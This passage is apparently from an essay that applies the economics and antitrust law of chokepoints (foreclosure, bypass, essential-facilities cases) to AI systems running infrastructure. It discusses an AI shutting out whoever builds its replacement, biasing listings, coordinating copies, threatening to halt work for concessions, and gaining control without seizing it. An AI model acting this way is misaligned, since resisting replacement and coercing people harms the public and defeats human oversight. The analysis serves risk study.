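This reply to the Chicago School is narrower than it may look. The owner forecloses only to recover the $360 it could have had all along, and never gets more. The problem also disappears if the hauliers can see each other's contracts, or if the owner collects tolls directly from the townspeople instead of selling through competing middlemen.

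Laboratory games partly support the theory. When players in the owner's role made secret offers, output was often higher and profit lower than when the offers were public. But the buyers didn't behave quite as the theory assumes. Riordan reports that they often rejected offers that left them very little, although accepting would have earned them more. If people react the same way to a real chokepoint, a holder that demands nearly all of V − W risks getting nothing.

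An AI system that traded favours could face the same disbelief. Suppose it ran a payment network and offered one bank faster service than its competitors in return for political support. The bank would have to wonder whether the system would soon offer everyone else the same deal. But a system that ran both the bridge and one haulier's lorries, and pursued the same ends in both, might get the benefits of a merger without a formal merger that a regulator could review. Both points are inferences, since Hart and Tirole were writing about firms that share profits.

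### Going around the bottleneck

Few bottlenecks are complete. Suppose a second network could connect the shops at a cost of $5 each. The payment firms would then pay the first network no more than $5 per shop, and its owner's income would fall from $800 to $500. Economists call this alternative a bypass. Once it is available, it limits the fee even if all 100 shops stay with the first network.

A bypass also changes how an owner should treat its competitors. If the owner also runs a payment firm and refuses to serve a rival, the rival goes to the second network and the owner gets nothing. Rey and Tirole show that the owner does better by selling the rival limited access at the price it would have paid elsewhere. So where there is a workable bypass, one should expect owners to charge their rivals a lot but seldom refuse them. An owner also gains less from merging with a customer when the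 bypass is good.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell access to an AI model while competing with their own customers. Such a company might give outside developers worse service than it gives its own application. Its incentive to do so is weaker where developers can easily switch between several companies' models, and stronger where they have built a product around one model's features or trained that model further for their own use. The point about switching is a qualification that the paper's formal analysis doesn't test, because it includes only one provider, but it is what the theory of bypass would predict.

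### When exclusion pays

According to *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018), most explanations of foreclosure are that the firm cannot extract enough from its customers in other ways, for example because it is tempted to oversell or because its prices are regulated.

Suppose a regulator caps the network's fee at $3 but leaves the payment firms free to set their own prices. The owner now earns $300. If it can drive the payment firms out and serve the shops itself, it can charge $10 and earn $800 again. It would even gain by excluding the firm with costs of $1, because under the cap it can't raise its fee to collect that firm's savings.

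Even the Chicago School accepts this exception, which Farrell and Weiser call Baxter's Law after the official who championed the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T. Regulators controlled the price of AT&T's local service, and it allegedly denied competitors in long-distance calls and equipment equal access to its network, which let it sell equipment at inflated prices.

A regulator that caps the fee will often also require the owner to serve everyone. The owner can then serve its competitors badly. Rey and Tirole warn that it may connect them late or give them a poorer connection. They also describe the computer systems, developed by the major airlines, that travel agents once used to book flights. Before American regulators intervened in 1984, smaller airlines seemed to pay high fees and still have their flights displayed where few agents would look. An AI system that ran such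 a service would decide the order of millions of listings a day, and a bias in that order would be harder to notice than a refusal to serve a competitor.

Regulators who cap the price of a chokepoint protect its users from the owner but also leave them with more to lose, an effect on leverage that these economists don't discuss. With the fee at $3, each shop pays $5 for something worth $10 to it, so it would lose $5 a month if it were cut off. An owner that obeys the law can't take that $5, but an intruder, or an operator that had stopped obeying the law, could threaten to.

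Exclusion can also lose the owner money now but protect its profit later. Suppose the owner, no longer under a price cap, shuts out the firm with costs of $1 and so gives up $100 a month this year. Next year another company may build a network. If the $1 firm is still in business, competition in both networks and payments will cut the owner's profit to, say, $200 a month. If the $1 firm has gone, the newcomer can reach the shops only through the owner's payment business and may decide not to build. In that case the owner keeps its $800 a month, having given up $100 a month for a year to save $600 a month afterwards.

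Fumagalli and Motta show that this can work if the excluded firm needs its early income to survive. The owner's incentive is stronger when it can't keep the new network out, because it can then use its hold over the shops to take a share of the newcomer's profits. Exclusion is less likely to work against a newcomer that enters both businesses at once, because each business makes the other more worthwhile.

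Microsoft similarly campaigned against the Netscape web browser in the 1990s, even though the browser made Windows more useful, because it might eventually have let people run their programs without Windows. Farrell and Weiser treat this as a case where the owner cared more about protecting its bottleneck than about having good products to go with it.

These cases come closest to what worries people about an AI system. The owner gives up income now so that its customers have nowhere else to go later, as the bridge owner might ask the town to close its boatyard. Even a company that cares only about money will sometimes do this.

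It is less clear how often companies exclude rivals. Riordan reviews research on mergers between cement makers and concrete firms, which found that concrete prices tended to fall and sales to rise as local markets became more integrated. In cable television, Rey and Tirole cite evidence that operators with their own channels excluded rival channels, but by Riordan's account the same operators also sold more subscriptions. So companies do exclude rivals, but customers may still gain from a merger. However, no concrete firm could press a whole society for concessions, and these studies provide little evidence of how the owner of a power grid would behave.

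### A holder that does not want the money

According to Fumagalli and Motta, the Chicago critique is about incentives. It holds that the owner of an essential input may well be able to exclude its competitors but would rarely want to. The payment network's owner could disconnect the $1 firm tomorrow, but would lose $100 a month by doing so. That loss protects the firm only if the owner cares about it.

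Even ordinary companies sometimes act against their own interests. Farrell and Weiser list incompetence among the exceptions to the theory, citing Apple, which in the 1980s kept its operating system for its own computers and lost the chance to lead the market that Microsoft went on to dominate. Such mistakes by a monopolist often hurt its customers as well as its shareholders.

The best evidence on holders with other goals concerns state-owned companies. Sappington and Sidak (2003), in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, model one whose managers also want it to be large. They measure its size by its revenue and give revenue a weight of $w$, between zero and one, and profit a weight of $1-w$. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the company in effect maximises

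$$\text{revenue} - (1-w)\times\text{cost}$$

When $w$ is one half, the state company behaves as if someone else paid half its costs. Suppose delivering a parcel brings in $10 and costs $6. A private company gains $4 by winning that parcel from a competitor, but the state company values the win at $7, so it will do more to win the parcel. In the model, the less the company cares about profit, the more it spends on raising its competitor's costs. The United States Postal Service, for instance, can bar other delivery companies from using customers' mailboxes, so they may have to make several trips to deliver a package. Sappington and Sidak add that fines may not deter a company that cares little about profit or can pass the fines on to taxpayers.

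The result depends on what the company wants instead of profit, so indifference to profit does not by itself make a company hostile to its competitors. A company that wanted its competitors to do well would treat them less harshly. One that tried to maximise the combined benefit to customers and companies would not generally sell below cost, whereas the company in the model sometimes does.

None of these economists applies the point to an AI system with goals of its own, so extending it from state companies to AI is an inference. A system that wanted as much work or data as possible to pass through it would resemble the state company in the model. If it wanted only to keep the network running, it would have little reason to exclude anyone. If it wanted to avoid being replaced, it might shut out whoever was building the replacement and accept the loss. In all three cases, the $100 a month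 would protect the efficient firm much less than it does against a profit-seeking owner.

A bypass limits the holder's leverage whatever the holder wants, because the limit depends on the shops' options. If the second network can connect a shop for $5 a month, no holder can get more than that out of the shop, in money or anything else. A holder with unusual goals might still cut the shops off and gain nothing from them, but that would be disruption rather than leverage.

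Money would also matter indirectly to most AI systems. A system that needs chips and electricity has to pay for them, unless somebody else does. If it runs the network for a company, the shareholders want the $900. They would probably ask why their operator had turned away its best customer, and they might replace it. They would be less likely to notice if it only served that customer a little more slowly than the others. The owners' wish for profit therefore restrains the system only while they can see how much money its choices lose them and can still replace it.

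## The case that an AI would be given control without seizing it

The MIRI essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will give up the ability to replace an AI operator through a long series of purchases that each make sense at the time. Companies and governments would install an AI system at a chokepoint because it worked, so the system would not need to buy or capture the chokepoint. By the time they wanted to remove it, doing so would cost too much.

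### Why people would hand over the keys

The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI systems for choosing trades. One employs a team to work out the reasons for each recommendation before acting on it, while the other makes every trade the AI recommends. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Asking the AI to explain its recommendations is only a partial solution, since people want a very capable system precisely for problems they can't work out themselves.

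Competition also affects which AI people install. Most buyers want the best they can afford, and each leading AI company is trying to build one system that does everything better than the rest. Even if the market stays divided among many systems, which the essay treats as possible, a system capable of threatening humanity would be among the strongest in existence, so customers would probably already be using it across the economy.

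Installing an AI system makes it harder to justify going without one. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Saving 100 was normal before the hospital bought the system, but a director who later wants to remove it would have to accept 100 more deaths every week.

A general shutdown would also need agreement. The essay describes a scenario in which a few researchers find that turning off the internet for three days would avert a catastrophe. Engineers could do it, but no authority has the trust of both left and right, let alone of America, Europe, Russia and China, and a measure that cost lives and billions of dollars would attract organised opposition. According to the essay, people would probably argue until it was too late.

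*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* would not count an AI system that gained control this way as having attempted a takeover, because the system need not have planned anything. The framework also assumes that an AI system attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. A system that already ran the bridge might see such a chance where an outsider would not.

### A minute without lights

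The essay's historical example is Thomas Edison's death in 1931. By its account, the American government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

President Hoover gave a different account. In his *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931), he wrote that hundreds of citizens had suggested a national tribute, and that one suggestion was to turn off the current at the generating plants. He made inquiries and found that this would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed power. He mentioned neither a two-minute plan nor an outcry over money.

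Hoover's version is good evidence that removing a system becomes more harmful as people come to depend on it. The country relied on electricity so heavily that he would not risk losing it for a minute. The story is much weaker evidence that institutions can't agree on a shutdown, since Hoover made a sensible decision alone after asking some questions. The power cut would also have been only a gesture, and a government that thought leaving the grid on was more dangerous than shutting it off would face a different choice.

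The essay anticipates this reply and concedes that survival is a stronger motive than honouring an inventor, but it says that people can act together against a threat only if they all believe in it. That seems right, and people would have little reason to believe an AI system was a threat if it had run the bridge perfectly for years.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without supposing that any AI system seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions need people. Companies need workers, and about 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

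If AI did most of this work, states would need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. A government could use those taxes to pay everybody an income, but citizens would then rely for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

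The paper describes one way people could lose the ability to override an AI. Once they expect AI to take over a job, they stop learning how to do it, and employers stop training them. Few people would spend years learning to work a lifting bridge if they thought the job would soon disappear, so the town could lose its ability to run the bridge by hand before it had finished handing control to the AI.

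This process doesn't have to involve leverage, since nobody has to make a demand. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence because they have less and less to offer that anyone wants. But that loss could also strengthen an AI's leverage, since a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to take a facility back on their behalf.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because inventors may make something possible but other people decide whether to pursue it.

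This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They expect competitors to displace those who resist, and they warn that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. But those are predictions, and Jedlička is right that opposition could change the outcome. Social conflict could also make the outcome worse, because patients, shopkeepers and soldiers who relied on an AI system might organise to prevent its removal. Jedlička includes both lock-in and emotional attachment among the forces at work.

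### What operators let AI do now

Both arguments imply that people will give AI systems more and more authority to act. In finance and electricity, the evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems are used very widely but are given authority to act much less often.

On 26 October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of how UK financial firms use AI. Jakubowski (2026) covers it in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more of the results in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Four-fifths of the firms had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, but just 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100 firms completed the survey, and the results are self-reported.

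The same article reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. This fits poorly with the story of the two investment firms, because few businesses compete harder than these four. Perhaps AI does not yet beat their traders reliably enough. The banks and funds may also fear a rare, ruinous mistake, a risk the story does not include.

Other figures are very different. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, which found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The surveys are probably counting different things. An agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, but not a high degree of it.

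There is also no clear trend. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the British survey of 2024 found that 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2 percent, but it is a share of firms rather than uses, so the match doesn't show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52 percent of financial firms worldwide were adopting agents, more than half of them only in pilot projects. The most mature use of AI was writing software, which 42 percent of firms had fully deployed. The report warns that AI produces so much code so quickly that human review is becoming less effective. This may matter more than the trading figures, because a bank that forbids AI to approve payments may still let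 it write the program that approves them.

Electricity companies seem to be more cautious, and the uses of AI described here are all advice or planning. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes AI that forecasts demand and decides which maintenance is most urgent. Companies hold back from wider use partly because they can't audit the results, and one expert said that most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new connections.

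*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage the grid and support its operators in real time. These tools can gain control without any formal decision, because an operator who has ten seconds to respond and has accepted the last thousand recommendations keeps only formal authority.

The argument from competition is weakest for chokepoints. An investment firm that checks every trade may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a grid operator's customers can't switch to another grid. The pressure to delegate has to come from other sources, such as rising demand, a shortage of staff or a government that wants to keep up with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push governments to adopt AI, so the pressure might still be strong.

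### Seven months to remove one company's AI

The American military's recent experience shows how disruptive it can be to remove an AI system already in use. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's insistence on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the time of the designation, Claude was part of several military systems, including Maven, a platform run by the contractor Palantir that analysts use to sort intelligence.

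The Pentagon meant to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of 5 October that it had done so, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier.

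Michael also said that Maven's users liked the replacements. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael and the technology chief both had an interest in saying so. Still, the episode counts against the essay's pessimism, because a huge organisation removed one of its main AI suppliers in a little over seven months, and doing so took a decision by the defence secretary rather than a national consensus.

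The Pentagon had two advantages that it might lack against a hostile AI system. First, other suppliers were eager to take over. OpenAI, Google and xAI all expanded their military work, and *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were soon telephoning start-ups too. Second, Claude remained in use during the move, so the military never lost everything at once. A system that wanted concessions could stop work on the first day, and if replacing it took seven months, a service such as a ferry could be out for that long.

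An AI system is even harder to remove if nobody knows where it is being used. City & State (2026) reported that New York State's comptroller found New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used, although an audit had examined the city's oversight of AI in 2023.

### Why the chokepoint would be AI itself

The Pentagon replaced Claude with several other models. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. Using several protects the department against any single supplier, but it still needs AI.

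Suppose an AI controller times the bridge's lifts so well that the town's trade reaches $100,000 a week, and a competing company's controller would bring it to $98,000. The first controller can then gain at most $2,000 a week by threatening to stop work. When the town installed it, the old bridge-keeper could keep trade at $90,000 by working the bridge by hand. Ten years later the keeper has retired and the shops have arranged their deliveries around the AI's timetable, so trade would fall to $50,000 with a novice working by hand. If every controller on the market stopped work together, the town would lose $50,000 a week.

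The argument that operators can use several models is therefore right about the $2,000. Many operators already do. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's, so many firms must use more than one.

The MIRI essay itself raises another objection, that AI makes it easier to switch systems. Companies used to keep old software because rebuilding their systems and converting their data took so much work, and AI increasingly does that work for them. This too reduces their dependence on any one model. But although companies could replace one AI with another more easily, people would still need retraining before they could take the work back from AI.

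Companies can also build different products on the same underlying model, so a bank that buys its fraud detection, customer service and backup system from three firms might depend on a single model without knowing it. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the most important AI systems at British financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms told regulators they understood such systems in depth, and that 81 percent relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. A fault in a shared model could affect all its users at once. If the model had aims of its own, its copies might also act together, and a rule requiring its maker to treat all customers alike would not prevent that.

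It is harder to see how models from competing companies would combine. They would have to stop work at the same time, make compatible demands and all resume work when those demands were met. In a simulation at the Wharton business school, trading programs that never communicated came to manipulate prices by responding to one another. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned in November that separate AI agents reacting to similar information could amplify swings in the markets. Both cases show that separate systems can do harm together without a plan. Neither comes close to a joint demand, so for now the $50,000 is an upper limit, and no one has a clear way to collect it.

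Regulated industries are slow to give AI authority to act, but not to adopt it. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* puts the share of financial firms using AI in 2024 at around 75 percent, well above the average for the economy, and by 2026 it was 86 percent. The government is trying to speed up adoption. Staff also notice every day how much caution slows their work. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where officials can't yet build agents. People will keep asking to delegate work to AI, though regulation can delay this for years.

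The town can reduce the $50,000 only by keeping somebody who can work the bridge by hand. That means paying a salary every year for a skill it hopes never to use, and a manager who cut the post would look efficient until the controllers stopped. Financial firms seem to see the danger. In the Cambridge survey, 60 percent of established institutions were concerned about losing human oversight and about "collective forgetting", compared with 42 percent of regulators, who could require every firm to keep the skill.

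## What courts have required before calling a facility essential

The leverage an AI system gained from running a facility would depend on how hard it was for others to do without that facility. American courts have ruled on a similar question for more than a century. When a company complains that a competitor controls something the company needs, such as a bridge or a power line, judges decide whether the company could reasonably have built or found its own. If it could not, they may call the bridge or power line an essential facility and order the owner to share it.

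Most of these lawsuits rest on the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section forbids agreements that restrain trade, and its second forbids monopolising. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court drew earlier rulings together into a test that other courts have used since. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report on monopoly law that the department withdrew in 2009, lists the four things a competitor has to prove:

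1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The first two requirements are close to the definition of a chokepoint, but many people must depend on a chokepoint, while one excluded competitor is enough for a lawsuit. The third requirement is a refusal of access, so court records, like outage records, seldom show the demands that people met.

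### Two dozen railways and one way across

The oldest case also looks the most like a chokepoint. In the early 1900s, twenty-four railways ran to St. Louis, but none ran through it. About half stopped on the Illinois bank of the Mississippi, and the rest ended in or near the city on the other side. To cross, they depended on a few bridges, ferries and connecting tracks controlled by the Terminal Railroad Association. Fourteen of the railways owned the association, and those fourteen had about a third of the railway mileage in the United States.

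The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) describes how the Association gained control of three once-competing systems for moving trains across the Mississippi: the Eads Bridge, the Merchants Bridge and the Wiggins ferry. When Congress authorised the Merchants Bridge, it barred shareholders in any other bridge company from buying into it. Congress later removed the ban, and the Association bought control. In 1902 the Rock Island railway tried to secure its own route into the city by buying the ferry company. The Association bid against it until the two sides made a deal that made the Rock Island a part-owner of the Association and gave the Association the ferry.

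Both bridges were open to any railway that paid the toll. But trains could reach them only over connecting tracks that the Association controlled, so it could still decide which railways reached them. An AI system might likewise gain more leverage from running the software that connects banks to a payment network than from running the network itself.

The Association let the ten railways that were not owners use its tracks for the same charges the owners paid. But those railways had no right to this access, and any owner could veto a new member. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the arrangement violated both sections of the Sherman Act. The government wanted the three systems separated again, but the Court instead told the owners to admit any railway on equal terms, to serve non-members on terms as nearly equal as possible, and to drop discriminatory charges on local freight. The Court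 would break up the Association only if the companies could not agree on a plan. The parties were still litigating in 1924, when the Supreme Court reversed an order that had found some of them in contempt of the decree.

*Terminal Railroad Revisited* (Reiffen and Kleit, 1989) examines the court record and finds no evidence that the owners locked out their competitors, although lawyers later cited the case as an example of this. A former manager of the Association, testifying for the government, said that all railways could use the terminals on the same terms. The government complained that the owners forced the other railways to use them. Reiffen and Kleit conclude that the owners had created an ordinary monopoly by buying up the competing ways across the river, and that only breaking it up would have solved the problem. Equal access does little for shippers if every railway is charged a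 monopoly price.

Maurer and Scotchmer, in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, defend the judges' choice to require sharing instead of a break-up. A railway engineer who advised the city had testified that a city's terminals should be unified as far as possible, and a break-up would have lost the savings from running them together. Maurer and Scotchmer think sharing could preserve those savings without monopoly prices, because the Association was supposed to charge only enough to cover its costs. They admit that the judges explained little about why prices would stay down. They add that without the nonprofit condition, equal treatment could have left prices higher than if the three systems had competed.

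### Who paid, and who built a bridge

The Association's pricing, as Reiffen and Kleit describe it, matters more here than the dispute over legal labels. The Association added 2 cents per hundred pounds, or 40 cents a ton, to freight moving between St. Louis and nearby places east of the river. The surcharge did not apply to freight passing through St. Louis on its way elsewhere, which could have crossed at Keokuk, Hannibal or several other towns, or to freight to and from much of the South, which could use the bridge at Memphis. It did apply to the city's coal. In 1907 more than 70 percent of that coal came from mines within 30 miles of East St. Louis, just across the river, and had no practical alternative route. The Association charged extra for using the same bridges only where customers had a poor outside option, as V − W predicts.

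The charge also did not apply to most of the traffic. *The “Rule of Reason” and an Unnatural Monopoly* (Brown, 2022) reports that 70 percent of the loaded freight cars that crossed the Eads Bridge in 1902 were passing through St. Louis to other destinations. Counting trains would therefore have greatly overstated the Association's leverage.

Customers who depended on the Association could eventually leave. A miller who sent most of his flour east moved his mill to Alton, Illinois, and said the Association's charge had a good deal to do with it. The judges wrote that the Association had a "grip upon the commerce of St. Louis", but its accounts for 1906 to 1909 show an average profit of $567,000 a year. Reiffen and Kleit warn that accounts are a poor guide to true profits, and that some owners may have taken more through the rent they charged the Association for tracks. Even so, the profit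 was modest given that St. Louis was the fourth-largest city in the country.

Brown points out that one railway had already entered St. Louis without the Association's facilities, although the judges wrote that none could in practice. The Illinois Traction System, which ran electric trains over a 400-mile network, asked in 1906 to use the Merchants Bridge. The Association refused, so the company built its own bridge, with tracks, yards and terminals on both banks, and opened it in September 1910, nineteen months before the ruling. The 3,079-page trial record mentions the company once, in passing, and the opinion mentions neither the company nor its bridge.

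This refusal weakens Reiffen and Kleit's claim that the Association denied access to no one, although they seem to have been right about what the trial record contained. About four years after the refusal, the regional company had a working bridge. Replacing the Association for everybody would probably have taken longer, since the company built this bridge for its own trains and two dozen railways could hardly have moved onto it at once. A four-year delay lets an owner demand a great deal from people who can't wait, but it doesn't give the owner permanent control.

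Being the only bridge had not always been worth much, either. The Eads Bridge opened in 1874 with a right under Illinois law to be the only bridge into downtown St. Louis for twenty-five years. But its company failed nine months later because the railways barely used the bridge and the ferry competed on price.

### News and ski slopes

Judges have sometimes ordered owners to share things that competitors could have done without. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the facility was a pool of news. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that supplied their local news only to one another. Its rules bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, which together had 83 percent of total circulation.

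A newspaper could easily join the Associated Press (AP) if it competed with no member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a fee based on what its competitors had paid since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, the fee came to more than $1.4 million. The judges struck down these rules and upheld an order that stopped AP from considering whether an applicant would compete with a member.

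The courts ruled against AP's members without finding AP's news indispensable. Maurer and Scotchmer note that the country had between twenty and thirty news agencies, two of them large enough to compete briskly with AP. The members lost because they had agreed among themselves to keep competitors out, and the law treats such agreements more harshly than a single company's refusal to deal. The case is good evidence of how courts treat cartels, but it doesn't show that newspapers had no substitute for AP.

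*Aspen Skiing* (1985) concerned ski mountains, which really are hard to duplicate. One company ran three of the four mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller one ran the fourth. They sold a joint ticket for years, until the larger company stopped and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had ended an apparently profitable arrangement without a good business reason. The Court declined to consider whether the mountains were an essential facility. According to Maurer and Scotchmer, the companies had to resume selling a joint ticket and divide the money according to where people skied.

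A facility can be impossible to copy and still give its owner little leverage. Terrain, finance, regulation and local opposition all stood in the way of a fifth mountain, but the larger company could not have used its three to extract much from anyone except its competitor, because skiers could go to another resort or stay at home.

### Four towns that wanted their own electricity

Otter Tail, a power company, sold electricity to the residents of 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts with four of them ran out, the citizens voted to set up municipal systems. Otter Tail refused to sell these systems wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had illegally monopolised the sale of electricity. The Court upheld an order that it sell and carry power for such towns, at rates that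 would compensate it and subject to oversight by the Federal Power Commission.

Access to other power lines explains much of what the opinion records about each town. Colman and Aurora could get power over other lines, so a refusal could not stop them, and Otter Tail turned to lawsuits. Elbow Lake, which had no other line, built its own generating plant and later persuaded the Commission to order a connection. Hankinson, which also had no other line, took its case to state and then federal regulators, but the town council withdrew the federal case and renewed Otter Tail's contract.

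Hankinson is the clearest example of leverage in these cases. The council apparently went against the citizens' vote because a company controlled the line into town. But the council conceded only a contract for retail electricity, which is far less than control of the town, and Elbow Lake held out against the same refusal.

Otter Tail could also use lawsuits to delay its own replacement. Towns paid for their systems by selling bonds, but a lawyer first had to certify that no litigation threatened the bonds' value, so even a meritless lawsuit could delay the funding. Between 1945 and 1970, twelve of Otter Tail's towns had contests over municipal power, and only three ended up with their own systems.

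The telephone case that produced the four-part test began when MCI, a newcomer to long-distance calls, needed AT&T's local exchanges to reach its customers. AT&T refused some connections and delayed others. The appeals court found that MCI could not economically duplicate millions of miles of cable to individual homes and businesses, and that regulators would not have allowed it. The jury awarded $600 million, which the trial court tripled to $1.8 billion as antitrust law requires, but the appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount. By then the government was breaking up AT&T, which settled the question of access. AT&T's prices were regulated, as Otter Tail's were, and Reiffen and Kleit suggest that this may explain why both companies refused access, as Baxter's Law would predict.

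Local telephone lines were probably the hardest of all these facilities to duplicate, but the judges did not accept that every connection MCI wanted was essential. Maurer and Scotchmer quote their reasoning on some of them, which was that MCI was already building its own network and had not adequately explained why it was entitled to use AT&T's facilities in the meantime. That may be fair in a dispute between two companies, but a coercer has leverage over people during the time they need to build an alternative.

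### Areeda's complaint

In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court came close to abandoning the essential-facilities doctrine. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and the plaintiff alleged that it had not done so properly. The Court found no antitrust violation. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building networks, requires judges to set prices and may help competitors to collude. It neither recognised nor rejected the doctrine, but said that it would not apply anyway where regulation already provided for access.

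Much of this scepticism goes back to Phillip Areeda, an antitrust scholar who wrote in 1989 that the idea "is less a doctrine than an epithet". He complained that the phrase labels an exception to the right to keep what one has built without defining when the exception applies. The Department of Justice finds this problem in each part of the four-part test. Judges must decide, for example, how expensive duplication must be before it is unreasonable, and whether an owner who offers access at a very high price has denied it. One of the limits Areeda wanted was that no court should impose a duty to deal that it can't explain or adequately supervise. Supervision is difficult. One witness told the department that General Motors and the Federal Trade Commission had argued for 19 years about what terms were reasonable. Lipsky and Sidak, in *Essential Facilities*, add that judges have never coherently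 explained where the doctrine stops.

The doctrine's defenders reply that conduct should not be legal just because the remedy is difficult. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told the department that the remedy is sometimes easy, because the monopolist already sells the same thing to other customers and the price is known. Maurer and Scotchmer say the critics' limits have been very effective at stopping lawsuits but almost useless for explaining when a duty to share should exist. They argue that judges should order sharing when it produces savings that separate facilities could not. Even Areeda accepted that a monopolist should sometimes have to deal. The doctrine has also survived *Trinko*. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) still introduces it as a generally recognised basis for liability.

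Areeda's complaint is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these rulings to find chokepoints, though the defenders may well be right about the law. The four-part test gives only a yes or no, so a facility that others could replace in four years can get the same answer as one that would take forty years to replace. Lipsky and Sidak note that courts have applied the doctrine to football stadiums as well as to the New York Stock Exchange.

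### Europe's stricter test and its exception

European lawyers usually call these refusal-to-supply cases, and for a long time the European test was more demanding. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with less than 4 percent of daily circulation, wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers. Mediaprint owned the service, and its papers had nearly half of the circulation.

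The European Court of Justice said that Mediaprint's refusal to deliver the smaller publisher's newspaper would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from that publisher, if Mediaprint had no objective justification, and if the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Post, shops and kiosks counted as substitutes even if less convenient. The publisher would also have to show that a second delivery service would be unprofitable even with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that a small newspaper could not afford its own.

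The American judges at St. Louis asked whether any single railway could afford its own crossing. For chokepoints, a better question is whether the users could afford a substitute together, because a threat against a whole society gives everyone a reason to help pay for one. No shop could build a second payment network, but a government or a group of large banks might, so a facility that is indispensable to each user may not be indispensable to all of them combined.

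In February 2025 the same court made a large exception to the indispensability test. Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make it work with an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority later fined it more than €102 million. The court held that the test does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for other businesses to use as well as itself. A refusal can then be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform, so long as the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and could charge for it.

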